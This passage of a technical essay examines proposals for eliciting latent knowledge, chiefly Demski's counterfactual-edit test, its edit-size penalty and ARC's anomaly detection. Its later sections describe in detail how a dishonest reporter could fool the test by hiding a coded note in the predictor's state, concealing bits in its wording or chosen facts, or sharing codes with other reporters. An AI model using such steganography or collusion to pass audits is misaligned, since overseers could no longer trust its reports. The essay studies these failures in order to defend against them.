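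One could train the predictor to use a smoother representation, for example by requiring its observations to depend continuously on its state, or its state to change continuously over time. The Alignment Research Center doubts that such a representation always exists. It also points out that the properties used to enforce smoothness can themselves change abruptly. For example, a small difference in a ball's momentum may determine whether it clears a ridge, and so lead to a large difference in its position a few seconds later. A representation that keeps such different futures apart has to separate the similar states that lead to them. The center had found no definition of continuity under which the translator reliably does better than the simulator.

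This counterexample depends on how the predictor stores things, so it would matter less if trained networks usually placed similar situations close together. There is some evidence that they do. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) found that two image classifiers place cats and dogs closer to each other than to cars. *Unconditional CNN denoisers contain sparse semantic representation of images* (2025) found that, in a network that removes noise from pictures, Euclidean distance between internal representations matched a distance between the kinds of image they stood for to within a factor of 2.9.

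But both results concern pictures that look alike. A real diamond and a screen showing one also look alike, so a network that arranges its states by appearance would place the state for a stolen diamond close to the state for an untouched one. A continuity penalty would then push the reporter towards giving the same answer in both cases.

### Why no distance on activations is guaranteed to work

Training judges a predictor by its forecasts, and many arrangements of activations lead to the same forecasts. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, shows this for networks in which a layer multiplies the state h by a table of weights W. For any invertible table D, one can replace h by Dh and W by WD⁻¹. The output is unchanged, because

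(WD⁻¹)(Dh) = Wh

but the distances between states may change a great deal. For example, the predictor could store the variable in edit A at a hundredth of its size and multiply it by 100 in the next step. Edit A would then have a magnitude of 0.03 instead of 3, which makes it smaller than edit B by all three measures.

Cain tried this on a small image classifier, stretching some directions up to 20 times as much as others. All the predictions stayed the same, but for about 37% of images the nearest neighbour was a different image. The experiments covered only small networks. Developers can remove this freedom to stretch the state without changing predictions by whitening, which rescales the state so that it varies equally in every direction. They can also freeze the predictor before training the reporter, so that training can't shrink or stretch the state to lower the penalty, but neither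 step makes the distance between two states match how much the situations they represent differ.

Whitening handles only linear transformations. A predictor could re-encode its states in any other way that its later steps can undo, including by swapping them around. The only distance that stays the same under every such swap is one that makes all pairs of different states equally far apart, so it can't distinguish small changes from large ones. Realistic training surely favours some encodings over others, but nobody has shown that it favours those in which the distance between states reflects differences in the facts people care about.

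Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, measured how well distance between activations tracks meaning. They gave the language model Llama 3.1 8B simple problems, such as finding the day four days after Monday. They averaged its activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then correlated distances between activations with distances between the model's output probabilities, where a correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise exactly in proportion.

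| Task | Straight-line distance | Distance along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Months | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Letters | 0.71 | 0.999 |
| Ages | 0.36 | 0.999 |

They also trained a network that is more like the predictor in the vault. It forecasts the next frame of a video in which a car tries to climb out of a valley. Its activations are similar when the car is at the wall on one side and when it is at the goal on the other. The position given by an honest reporter must therefore change by most of the length of the track when the activations change only slightly, and a continuity penalty based on straight-line distance punishes such changes.

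Distance along the curve avoids this problem, but Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the curve by grouping frames according to the car's true position. To do the same for hidden thefts, developers would have to know which states contain a diamond, which is what they want the reporter to tell them.

Another option is to measure the distance between two states by how much the predictor's forecasts differ, ignoring its activations. This distance doesn't depend on how the predictor encodes its states. But if a screen hides the pedestal, the predictor forecasts the same footage whether or not the diamond is there, so the distance between those two states is zero. To distinguish them, developers would have to include forecasts of what other actions would reveal, as Taylor's φ does, and the delusion box then becomes a problem again.

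### The comparison with adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. A picture of a panda may look the same to a person after the change, but the classifier may now confidently call it a gibbon. Many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the classifier's score. If a classifier multiplies each of 100,000 pixels by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 and adds the results, changing every pixel by 0.001 in the right direction moves the score by 10, though the Euclidean size of the edit is only about 0.3.

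A continuity penalty seems a natural remedy when an image classifier changes its answer although the picture has barely changed, since the answer should stay the same. In the predictor that stores sentences, though, inserting "not" is a small change that should change the answer. People can see whether a change to a picture should change the answer, and developers can train a classifier on altered pictures with the original labels. With two lists of activations, nobody can tell by looking whether the diamond has gone.

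Sensitivity rewards have the opposite weakness. A reporter whose answers swing in response to meaningless changes in the state has steep gradients, so the reward may favour the same fault that makes classifiers easy to fool. This matters more for the vault than for most classifiers, because the vault would search for plans that lead to states in which the reporter says the diamond is safe. Taylor, citing 2014 work by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, warns that a system that searches for whatever a classifier rates most highly tends to find such edge cases, because the training examples rarely cover them. The vault could therefore find a faulty "yes" without anyone trying to create one.

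## Penalising the size of the change needed to alter an answer

Demski's proposal, which won a prize in the 2022 contest, uses the reporter to rewrite the predictor's state. Developers pick a fact, make the smallest edit to the state that reverses the reporter's answer about it, then question the reporter about everything else. The size of that edit later became a penalty, on the theory that reversing a dishonest reporter's answer takes a larger edit.

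### Editing the state and asking again

The Alignment Research Center describes the procedure roughly as follows:

1. Run the predictor on a real case, which gives a state s, and let a person question the reporter about it.
2. Choose a question q and an answer a that differs from the one the reporter gave. Developers can draw these at random or let the person suggest them.
3. Find the smallest edit that turns s into a state s′ in which the reporter answers a.
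4. Recompute every variable that comes later in the predictor's computation than the edited ones.
5. Ask the reporter other questions about the new state without telling it about the edit.
6. Have the person judge whether the answers are plausible, and penalise the reporter if they aren't.

Suppose the real case is a quiet night with the diamond on its pedestal, q is "Is the diamond in the room?" and a is "no". An honest reporter changes the predictor's variable for the diamond's location. The recomputed forecast then shows an empty pedestal, and the answers to further questions should be consistent with a theft. For example, a guard who looks in will raise the alarm, but the building will still be standing.

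Everything earlier in the computation stays as it was, so the question is about this particular night. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2025) distinguishes interventions, which change a variable to observe the effects in general, from counterfactuals, which describe how a past episode would have gone if something in it had been different. Step 4 should therefore reuse any random numbers the predictor drew the first time. With fresh numbers, the guard might take a different route even without the edit, and the person could not tell which changes the edit caused.

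### What the person knows

The procedure is meant to catch a human simulator by having the person choose the scenario. Suppose the person asks for a state in which a thief has taken the diamond but the forecast footage is the same as before. The reporter supplies one and then, with no record of having done so, has to say where the diamond is. A human simulator predicts what somebody watching footage of the untouched pedestal would believe, so it answers that the diamond is in the room. The person marks this answer wrong because they asked for a theft.

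The earlier idea of a trusted operator who plays tricks on the camera relied on a similar advantage. But that operator had to carry out the trick in a real vault, so the labelled examples were limited to tricks a person could think of. Here the person knows the right answer without knowing how the theft could happen, even if it depends on an effect in transistors that no human has discovered.

Some simulators would fail even earlier. A reporter that doesn't understand how the predictor works can't change one fact and leave the rest alone. Its edit might remove the guard along with the diamond, and the person would notice that the forecast had changed in ways that don't follow from the request.

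The claim that the person knows what happened has a weakness, though. The edited state is one in which *the reporter's* answer is that the diamond is gone. If the reporter is honest, the predictor's own variables agree. If it is a simulator, the answer implies only that somebody watching the footage would think the diamond was gone. The person's extra knowledge therefore depends on the component being tested, and it exposes a simulator only if its answers are inconsistent.

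### Counterfactual correspondence

In *ELK Thought Dump*, Demski reaches the proposal by asking what makes part of a computation stand for a thing in the world. Demski had long favoured counterfactual correspondence as the answer. Two systems correspond in this sense if their parts can be paired so that changing a part of one system has the same effects, among the paired parts, as changing its partner has in the other.

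The idea belongs to computationalism, which Demski describes as the view that what is real is what is computed. Computationalists need a test for whether a physical object performs a given computation, because critics argue that without a strict test, every object performs every computation. For example, someone could pair a rock's states, second by second, with those of a calculator adding 2 and 3. This pairing fails the counterfactual test because it doesn't specify what the rock would have done if someone had pressed 4 on the calculator instead.

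A computer model of a hurricane has roughly the same causal structure as a real hurricane. If somebody raises the air pressure at one point in the model, the surrounding variables change much as they would in a real storm. If all models worked like this, developers could find the predictor's representation of a hurricane by looking for computations whose causal structure matches people's idea of a hurricane.

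People may be wrong about causes, so Demski suggests assigning a probability to each of several causal models and taking the probability-weighted average of the reporter's mismatch with them. Suppose model A has a probability of 0.9 and model B has 0.1. A reporter whose story differs from A by 2 units and from B by 10 gets an average mismatch of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8. A reporter whose story differs from A by 10 units and from B by 2 gets 9.2. A reporter whose story fits only an improbable causal model is probably a bad one.

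The problem is that predictors also reason backwards from evidence. Two ways of sampling from the same Bayes net show the difference. Forward sampling draws a value for each cause and then for its effects, so a change to a cause carries through to its effects, as it does in the world. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) starts with a guess for every unobserved node and repeatedly redraws these nodes based on the others, so a change to a node can affect both its causes and its effects.

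Suppose a scratch on the lock leads the predictor to infer that a thief came in last night. In the world, the thief caused the scratch, but inside the predictor, the scratch variable comes from the camera and determines the thief variable. Editing the scratch variable therefore makes the thief disappear, while editing the thief variable leaves the scratch in place. Anyone who matched causal structure from outside could easily conclude that the "scratch" variable stands for the thief. Demski calls such cases causality inversions.

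Demski responds by asking what the predictor thinks would follow from a change, rather than what follows from altering its internals. The reporter must learn to modify the predictor so that it reasons as if the change had happened. People then compare the reporter's account of the real and altered cases with their own model of the world. Demski expects the plausibility of a whole account to provide some evidence, but doesn't treat the human model as definitive, since the aim is to learn things people don't know.

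The contest version only partly avoids the original problem. Step 4 recomputes whatever comes later in the predictor's order of computation, which may differ from the order of causes in the world. After an edit to the thief variable, the scratch would still be on the lock. The Alignment Research Center therefore says that the procedure makes most sense for a predictor that literally does inference in a Bayes net.

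### A simulator can edit the footage

Now suppose the person asks only for the diamond to be gone and doesn't mention the footage. A simulator can edit the forecast video so that the pedestal looks empty. It then answers that the camera shows an empty pedestal, that somebody has probably taken the diamond, and that a guard watching the screen would raise the alarm. A person would expect these answers after a theft, but the predictor's own variable for the diamond still represents it as being in the room.

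Recomputation doesn't expose this, because the predictor computes the forecast footage last, so no later result can contradict it. The person could require every edit to leave the footage unchanged. A reporter that works only from the footage could then change its answer only by leaving itself a hidden signal. But this requirement would limit the test to thefts the camera misses, and an honest reporter would have to include in each edit a way to hide the theft from the camera.

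### The penalty

In July 2022 Hudson published a fuller explanation of Demski's proposal, and a reader asked how the training would work. In reply, a commenter, apparently Hudson, suggested penalising the size of the change needed to alter the reporter's answer. An honest reporter's answer alters when the fact does, but a human simulator's alters only if an observer's would, so the change must also produce something the observer can see.

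The reply gives no formula, but the idea is easy to write as one. Let R(s, q) be the reporter's answer to q in state s, and let d(s, s′) be the distance between two states. Then

D(s, q, a) = the smallest d(s, s′) over all states s′ for which R(s′, q) = a

total loss = loss on the questions + λ × average of D(s, q, a)

The average runs over many cases, questions and alternative answers, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

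In a small example of the intended effect, the state has ten variables, each 0 or 1. One records whether the diamond is in the room, and another records whether a screen is in front of the camera. The other eight are patches of the forecast video. Each patch shows part of a diamond if either the diamond or the screen is there, since the screen has a picture of the diamond on it. Distance is the number of variables changed.

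In the real case there is a diamond and no screen, so all eight patches show a diamond. The direct translator reads the diamond variable, so one change turns its "yes" into a "no". If an observer decides that the diamond has gone once five of the eight patches look empty, the human simulator needs five changes, so the penalty favours the translator.

Even here, the result depends on when developers measure. They can count the changed variables before or after step 4, and they can check for the new answer before or after it.

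| Count changes | Check the new answer | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before recomputing | Before recomputing | 1 | 5 |
| Before recomputing | After recomputing | 1 | 1 |
| After recomputing | After recomputing | 2 | 5 |

The middle row is a tie because changing the diamond variable makes the predictor blank out the video, which changes the simulator's answer too. In the last row, removing the diamond alone would also change all eight patches, for a total of nine variables, so the translator's smallest edit removes the diamond and adds a screen, which leaves the video unchanged. The contest's procedure finds the edit first and recomputes afterwards, as in the top row.

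### When the honest edit is larger

The advantage disappears if the predictor records the diamond in many places. Suppose it uses twenty variables instead of one, they all normally agree, and the translator answers according to the majority. Eleven of them must change before the translator reports that the diamond is gone. The simulator still needs only five changes, so the penalty now favours dishonesty. With k such variables, the translator needs one more than half of k, rounded down, which is fewer changes than this simulator needs only when k is 7 or less.

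Real footage helps because it is much larger than eight patches. If the diamond covers 50 by 50 pixels in each of 300 frames, it takes up 750,000 values. If a simulator's answer changes only when more than half of them look empty, altering that answer means changing 375,001 values. The predictor would have to spread the diamond over more than 750,000 variables to reverse the order. But this assumes that the simulator reads individual pixels. A predictor probably forms a compact description of the scene before it generates the video, and one variable in that description might determine whether the pedestal will look empty. The evaluator also sees the proposed actions, so changing one action to "carry the diamond out" could convince an observer without any change to the video.

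Nor does a smaller edit settle which reporter wins, since the total loss has other terms. Say that one sampled question in ten concerns the diamond, and that the rest concern things in plain view, for which both reporters need the same edit. The translator's advantage of four changes becomes 0.4 on average. If people mislabelled 10 of 10,000 training questions in ways a simulator reproduces, the simulator's loss on the labels is lower by 0.001. Training then prefers the translator only if

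λ × 0.4 > 0.001

or λ > 0.0025. That is easy to arrange, but people also judge the answers that follow each edit. An honest reporter may describe consequences that the predictor expects and people find strange. If they reject 3% of its answers and only 1% of the simulator's, and rejections count as much as labelling errors, λ has to exceed 0.0525.

Making λ very large is risky. The penalty falls on answers that are hard to change, so it favours any reporter whose answers flip after a slight edit to the state, whether or not the edit means anything. The contest entries that rewarded sensitivity to the state have the same weakness. Ordinary labels don't prevent this, because they apply to real cases and not to edited states. The only safeguard is the person's judgement of the answers after each edit, which counts for less as λ grows.

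### Training the reporter or the predictor

The reply in the discussion says that developers train the predictor with this penalty. That may be a slip, because the reader had asked about training the reporter, and the argument is about which reporters need larger edits. Hudson also wrote there that a larger minimum change "might hurt with specifying the direct reporter", which suggests that the penalty was meant to select a reporter. On this reading, developers freeze the predictor, and training can lower the penalty only by changing how the reporter reads the predictor's states.

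On a literal reading, the penalty also adjusts the predictor, which would push the predictor to arrange its state so that small edits change answers. In the example, the predictor could replace the twenty diamond variables that defeated the penalty with a single variable, cutting the translator's edit from eleven changes to one.

But the predictor could just as well add a variable for whether the pedestal will look empty, and a simulator that reads it would need one change instead of five. The literal version therefore seems to need a further reason why the predictor would reorganise its record of the diamond and not its record of the video. Any reorganisation might also make the forecasts worse.

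Another family of contest entries tried to encourage honest translation by making it useful to the predictor. In the version the Alignment Research Center describes, the predictor runs for a while and stops. The reporter translates its state into human terms, a separate AI reasons about it using human concepts, and the reporter translates the result back for the predictor to use. An honest translation could save the predictor some work, whereas a simulator gains nothing from the separate AI's reasoning because it has already done the human reasoning itself.

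The counterexample is a fictional description that is even more useful. The reporter could describe a room with a computer in the corner, running a calculation whose result decides what happens next. The AI that reasons in human terms would then do that calculation, and the predictor needs the result. The predictor therefore has an incentive to use the reporter, even though the reporter's description has almost nothing to do with the vault.

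### Editing inputs instead of states

Developers might change the predictor's input, such as the proposed actions, and rerun the predictor instead of editing its state. When a reader asked what would go wrong with this, Hudson replied that input changes are a subset of state changes, because the input acts through the state and some states correspond to no input. Hudson saw no particular reason why input changes wouldn't work, apart from the problems that state edits already have and the need for larger changes.

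Searching fewer states cannot make the required change smaller. The small example has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, but inputs can produce only four of them, because the diamond and the screen determine the video. From the state with a diamond and no screen, the nearest of the four without a diamond has a screen in place and is two changes away. The only one in which the pedestal looks empty has no diamond, no screen and eight empty patches, and is nine changes away. The translator therefore needs two changes and the simulator nine, a wider gap than before.

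The restriction can also make the translator's penalty smaller than the simulator's again when the predictor spreads the diamond over twenty variables. The translator needs 21 changes, twenty for the diamond and one for the screen. The simulator needs 28, twenty for the diamond and eight for the video, because in this world the pedestal looks empty only if the diamond has really gone. But this result depends on thieves having only one kind of trick. If they could also put up a screen that shows an *empty* pedestal, the simulator would need only nine changes, one for the new screen and eight for the video, and its penalty would again be the smaller one.

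These figures still compare states. Developers could instead count changes to the actions, which avoids measuring distances between activations. The simplest way to get rid of the diamond may then be an open theft, in which the vault unlocks the door and a thief walks out with the diamond. An honest reporter and a simulator would both answer that the diamond is gone. Whenever an open theft is the smallest change that alters both answers, the penalty doesn't distinguish between the two reporters.

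*Auditing LMs with counterfactual search* (Pfau, 2024) develops an input-based method for language models. It considers a model that knows of a flaw in a text and knows that people would overlook it. In Pfau's example, a paper claims that a certain kind of network can't plan without writing out its reasoning, and supports this with code that shows a small network failing. The failure depends on how the code represents each symbol's position, and a better scheme would make the task manageable. The language model nevertheless calls the paper trustworthy.

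A search then looks for a nearby version of the text on which the model gives a different verdict or can be proved wrong. Here that would be the same paper with the better scheme in its code. If the model calls the new version untrustworthy, it contradicts its first verdict. If it calls it trustworthy, somebody can run the code and see the network succeed. With x for the original text, x′ for the altered one and y′ for the new verdict, the search maximises

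log P(y′ | x′) + log P(x′ | x) − log P(x′)

where all the probabilities come from a language model. The last two terms measure how much more probable the altered text becomes once the model has seen the original. A Spanish translation counts as close even though nearly every word is different, because the English makes it predictable. A change that follows some pattern the model has learnt can also count as close, even if people don't know the pattern.

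Pfau notes that Demski's edits directly change a variable inside the predictor, while these edits change it only through the text. That makes it harder to change one thing at a time. A version of the paper with a newer scheme for positions would probably have other new features, because it would have been written later, and the person might not see which one mattered. The search may also return meaningless texts that exploit quirks of the model.

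The only test so far is small. Pfau had GPT-4 rewrite one passage 25 times in another author's style and used a second model to score the versions. Pfau learnt something about that author's style from the results but doesn't regard them as strong evidence for the method. A commenter objected that the most revealing change to a flawed experiment is often one that no human would make when rewriting it, so the model would give it a tiny probability and the search would miss it. Pfau replied that a text can score well overall even if its opening words are very unlikely, but neither had a test to settle the matter.

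An advantage of input edits is that people can check their effects. Anthropic built a system that finds unexpected behaviour in a language model, edits the prompt and records whether the behaviour changes. In *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict these outcomes from a transcript, either alone or with five uses of one of three tools that read the model's activations. None of the tools improved its predictions. These predictions could be scored because every edited prompt had been run. If an edit removes the diamond from a predictor's internal state, the only evidence of its effect is the reporter's answers. But prompt edits only test what a model does, and what the predictor shows doesn't change when a theft is hidden.

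### Keeping the test for a final audit

According to the reply that proposed the penalty, developers can also use the edits to audit a finished reporter, by trying many of them on it. If the reporter turns out to be a simulator, the audit doesn't show how to fix it, so developers have to scrap it and start again.

Developers could also drop the penalty and use the edits only for the audit. The argument for this is that training on a test tends to make it less reliable. Gradient descent lowers the penalty in whatever way is easiest, which may make the edits small without making the reporter honest. If the reporter never trained on edited states, training hasn't adapted it to them. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues more generally that some imperfect measures of alignment should be used in training and others held in reserve. The measures developers leave out of training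 determine how well they can still measure alignment and how much retraining costs.

Training only involves comparing reporters and favouring the one with the smaller edits, but an auditor with one finished reporter needs to know what size is suspicious. Five changes indicated a simulator in the example, while eleven were normal for a translator whose predictor used twenty variables. Which variables the edits change may be more informative than how many. If every edit that changes the answer about the diamond also changes something an observer can see, the reporter is probably basing its answers on what observers see.

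How much a pass is worth also depends on how often training produces honest reporters in the first place. Suppose honest reporters pass the audit 90% of the time and simulators 5% of the time. If half of all training runs produce an honest reporter, then

P(honest | pass) = 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95

If only 1% do, the figure drops to about 0.15, and developers would need about 17 runs on average to get one pass. Restarting after each failure also selects for reporters that pass the audit, as training would, but more slowly. A method that produces only simulators has about a 64% chance of getting at least one past the audit in twenty attempts.

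## Hidden messages, diffuse knowledge and attempted repairs

Demski's test works only if developers can find a small edit that really changes the fact in question and no dishonest reporter can pass with a smaller edit. The Alignment Research Center published a counterexample to each assumption.

### Knowledge without a fixed place

Editing is easiest when the reporter is local and always reads the same variables. The predictor that recorded the diamond in twenty variables still allowed such a reporter. The honest edit was large, but developers could look in the same twenty places every time.

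The predictor that keeps a list of statements is a harder case because the statements have no fixed order. Suppose line 212 is "the diamond is in the vault" and another line gives the reading of the pressure plate under the diamond. If developers change only line 212, the list contradicts itself, because the diamond is gone but the plate still registers its weight. Recomputing the later lines doesn't help if the predictor inferred the diamond's presence from the plate reading, as it inferred the thief from the scratched lock.

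Nobody has specified how a predictor would continue from a contradictory list, so an honest reporter might give strange answers to the follow-up questions, and people would reject those answers. To avoid this, the edit has to change every statement that bears on the diamond, which makes it large.

The smallest edit may also be hard to find. In a state of 1,000 variables that are each 0 or 1, there are 1,000 ways to change one variable and about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to change ten. A gradient-based search doesn't have to try them all, but it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest edit. If ten changes would have been enough and the search returns thirty, the honest reporter is penalised for thirty.

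There are several ways to define an edit for a non-local reporter, and the Alignment Research Center doubts that any of them works. It lists no measurements of how real predictors store facts.

### A note in place of an edit

A dishonest reporter can also pass without any genuine edit. The Alignment Research Center describes one that works as follows:

1. The reporter checks one particular part of the predictor's state, called the signal.
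2. If the signal looks normal, the reporter answers as a person would after watching the footage.
3. If the signal looks altered, the reporter decodes the alteration as a description of a scenario, such as "a thief has taken the diamond but the footage is unchanged".
4. It then answers as a person would who had watched the footage and also knew about that scenario.

The signal is normal in every labelled episode, so this reporter gives the same answers there as an ordinary human simulator and can't be detected from the labels. When developers search for the smallest edit that produces the answer "no", they find one that alters the signal. The reporter then says that the diamond is gone, that something must be wrong with the camera, and that the guard hasn't noticed. These answers seem plausible to the person who asked for a hidden theft, but the rest of the predictor's state still represents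 a diamond on its pedestal.

The test relied on the person knowing something that a simulated observer would not. The altered signal works as a note that supplies that knowledge. Resetting the reporter doesn't remove the note, because the note is in the predictor's state, which the reporter has to read to answer any question.

A note can be small enough to fit in a single activation. If developers might ask for either answer to any of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, there are 2,000 possible requests, which 11 bits can distinguish (2¹¹ = 2,048). An activation stored as a 16-bit number can hold that many bits. Doubling the number of possible requests adds only one bit to the note, whereas a genuine edit may get larger as the predictor does.

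Training might reach such a reporter gradually. The penalty favours any reporter whose answer depends on one stray activation, and people's judgements after each edit then favour a reporter whose other answers change to match. This path is plausible, but nobody has demonstrated it. The counterexample requires only that the finished reporter scores better than an honest one.

### Weighing complexity against edit size

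Some invented numbers show how the penalty ranks these reporters. Suppose that all of them fit the labels equally well and that training minimises

total cost = complexity + w × edit size

where w is the weight on edit size.

| Reporter | Complexity | Edit size | Cost at w = 0.1 | Cost at w = 0.5 | Cost at w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 100 | 40 | 104 | 120 | 300 |
| Simulator that edits the footage | 20 | 400 | 60 | 220 | 2,020 |
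| Simulator that uses a note | 25 | 5 | 25.5 | 27.5 | 50 |

The translator has a lower cost than the footage-editing simulator when

100 + 40w < 20 + 400w

which means w > 80/360, or about 0.22. No weight gives it a lower cost than the note-using simulator, which is both simpler and needs a smaller edit. Raising w only widens the gap.

Now suppose that developers add noise to the state, so that a note survives only if it is longer and the reporter has some way to correct errors. Say this raises the note-using simulator's complexity to 30 and its edit size to 60. The translator then has the lowest cost when

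100 + 40w < 30 + 60w

or w > 3.5. But if the predictor's knowledge is non-local and the honest edit grows from 40 to 200, the translator again loses at every weight, since 100 + 200w is always more than 30 + 60w.

A larger weight can therefore help only when the honest edit is smaller. The weight needed is the difference in complexity divided by the difference in edit size, so it rises quickly as the edits become similar in size. If noise forced the note up only to 41 instead of 60, w would have to exceed 70. If a larger predictor raised the translator's complexity from 100 to 1,000, with the note at 60, the threshold would be 48.5. Such large weights make training more likely to favour reporters whose answers flip after any slight edit.

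### Making notes more expensive

Several repairs try to make notes larger or easier to spot. None of them rules notes out.

Demski suggested penalising a reporter that always looks for its note in the same place. An honest local reporter also reads the diamond variable from a fixed place, so the penalty would have to target variables that affect the answers to nearly every question. But the note can move. For example, the reporter could use the time shown in the footage to choose which of 1,000 activations to check. Over many episodes, each activation would then hold the note about 0.1% of the time, and none would stand out. This makes the reporter slightly more complex but leaves the note as small as before.

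Developers can use noise without knowing where the note is. After each edit, they add small random disturbances, ideally strong enough to destroy a note but too weak to alter the forecast. They repeat this many times and count how often the reporter's answers change. They do the same for real cases, and penalise a reporter whose answers change much more often in edited cases than in real ones.

Repeating a note can protect it from noise. If noise flips each variable 20% of the time, a majority vote among eleven copies is wrong only about 1.2% of the time. A note of five variables written twelve times takes up 60 variables, the size used in the calculation above. However, a predictor with a fifth of its variables flipped would hardly forecast anything, so real noise would have to be much weaker. At a 1% noise rate, a majority vote among three copies is wrong only 0.03% of the time. The note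 then needs 15 variables, fewer than the translator's 40, so the penalty favours the simulator again.

Noise may even harm honest reporters more than dishonest ones. If it changes whether the predictor expects the guard to arrive in time, a direct translator reports the change, but a simulator whose note also records the state before the noise can keep its answers steady.

Combining noise with the penalty on edit size limits how many copies of a note can be stored. If the honest edit has size 40, a five-variable note can have at most seven copies and still be the smaller edit. With 20% noise, about 16% of such notes would lose at least one variable. If the honest edit has size 200, the note can have 39 copies, and fewer than one in 2,000 would lose a variable at the same noise level. The combination rules out notes only if every sufficiently robust note is larger than the honest edit, and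 the objection about non-local knowledge is that the honest edit may be very large.

Developers could also inspect the reporter instead of the state, since a note is useful only if the reporter contains a simulation of a person. Some contest entries tried to detect this simulation by training another model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations, or by measuring how little the reporter had to change before it predicted people well. The Alignment Research Center replied that the simulation could be obfuscated, as it had said of the reporter that stores a copy of the predictor. Obfuscation would make the simulator more complex, but if its complexity rose from 25 to 60, it would still be simpler than the translator.

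### Separating the edit from the answers

A note works only if the reporter that answers the questions can decode it. One repair is therefore to train several reporters independently, then use one to make the edit and another to answer the questions. If each reporter has its own code, the second can't decode the first one's note. An honest reporter also exposes the fake edit, because it answers that the diamond is still in the room when the edit has only added a note.

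A failed test shows that at least one of the two reporters is dishonest but not which one, so developers penalise both. Suppose there are ten reporters, three honest and seven using notes in different codes. An honest reporter passes with two of the other nine, and a note-using reporter passes with none, so honest reporters are penalised less. Developers have to test every reporter at both editing and answering, because a simulator that understands the predictor well enough to make genuine edits fails only when it has to answer.

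The penalty works only if the dishonest reporters use different codes. If all seven share a code, each passes with six of the other nine reporters, while each honest one passes with only two, so the penalty favours dishonesty. Separately trained reporters might develop similar codes anyway, and training on these joint tests rewards any pair that can read each other's notes. Using the swap only in a final audit would remove that reward, but the codes might still be similar from the start.

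The Alignment Research Center made a related objection to entries that trained many reporters and kept those that agreed with the rest. Agreement helps only if some of the reporters are honest to begin with. If training tends to produce a particular kind of simulator, many of the reporters will be of that kind and will agree with one another.

Compressing the state can also block the message. One reporter edits the full state, a compressor condenses the result, and a second reporter answers from the condensed version. The compressor should discard an oddly altered activation that is irrelevant to the questions. If the edit was genuine, the second reporter receives a state with no diamond and no sign of the edit.

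Here too, developers can't tell which component caused a failure, so they have to penalise the reporters together. In effect, training treats both reporters as one model and rewards it for getting messages through. A message can survive if it changes something that the compressor has to keep. For example, if one of the questions is about the guard's coat, the first reporter might send a message by changing which hook the coat hangs on.

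The contest showed how hard it is to block every way a reporter can hide messages in its answers. One family of entries rewarded a reporter when its answers helped a second AI, for example to guess the predictor's activations. The simplest way for the reporter to cheat is to hide information in its wording. If every answer has four equally good phrasings, a hundred answers can carry 200 hidden bits. Entrants responded by restricting the possible answers, removing differences in wording, and requiring the answers to be consistent with one another.

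The Alignment Research Center then proposed that a reporter could hide information in its choice of a possible world. Many facts about a scene don't affect the footage, especially when someone may have tampered with the camera. A reporter could choose these facts to spell out a message while keeping its story consistent. The center conceded that there may be no efficient way to do this and treated the existence of one as a substantial extra assumption, which is why these entries won prizes.

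Compression seems the most promising of the repairs, because a hidden message would have to look like an ordinary fact. It would rule out hidden messages if the facts of the scenario fully determined the compressed state. Using separate reporters would also rule them out if no two reporters could share a code. No known method guarantees either condition.

### Flagging predictions that arise for unusual reasons

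By late 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was working almost entirely on a method that doesn't need a reporter. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes this method, which grew out of the earlier idea of asking why a reporter's answers are consistent. The method looks for an explanation of why the predictor forecasts footage of an undisturbed diamond, and raises an alarm if the explanation on a new input differs from the usual one. Without a reporter, there is no human simulator to rule out and nothing to read a hidden message.

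The method starts with episodes in which nobody tampered with the cameras. In the predictor's forecasts for these episodes, the diamond stays in place over time and looks the same from every angle. Developers look for an explanation of this pattern in the predictor's parameters and the kinds of input it receives. For a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms.

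Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The forecast footage looks the same, but the usual explanation doesn't apply because the arrangement of atoms was not stable. It doesn't apply even if the fake matches the diamond atom for atom, because the robber chose the fake to match, and the usual explanation doesn't involve such a choice.

Real forecasts have many causes, and a few training episodes may contain tampering that nobody noticed. The proposal therefore sets a small threshold ε that is higher than the total share of bad causes in training. Any set of causes that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the training pattern might be the complete set of good causes. The system flags a new case if any of these sets leaves out the cause at work in it.

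Suppose, with invented numbers, that ε is 0.5%.

| Why the footage shows a diamond | Share of training pattern | Can a permitted set leave it out? | Flagged on a new input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 96% | No | No |
| A guard stops the thief | 3.6% | No | No |
| A dog scares the thief away | 0.3% | Yes | Yes |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |

The system catches the tampering but also raises a false alarm about the dog. Lowering ε to 0.2% fixes this, because no permitted set can then leave out the dog. But ε has to stay above the share of tampering in the training data, so developers can do this only if that share is below 0.2%. The method also needs explanations that divide into natural parts. If a "part" could be any hand-picked collection of cases, some permitted set would leave out almost any new case and the system would flag everything.

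A harder problem arises when the vault protects the diamond in a new way. If no thief appeared in training, a clever defence is as unusual as a hacked camera, and the system may flag both.

ARC's tentative answer uses two sensors, the camera and a pressure plate. In an ordinary episode, the two agree because both respond to the diamond being there. A new defence also keeps the diamond there, so the sensors agree for the usual reason. If a robber deceives both sensors, they agree for a different reason, which isn't needed to explain the training data. The system would therefore accept a new cause of safety as long as it affects the sensors by keeping the diamond there. ARC describes this as plausible for the simple kinds of explanation it was studying, but had mostly set the idea aside until it understood explanations better.

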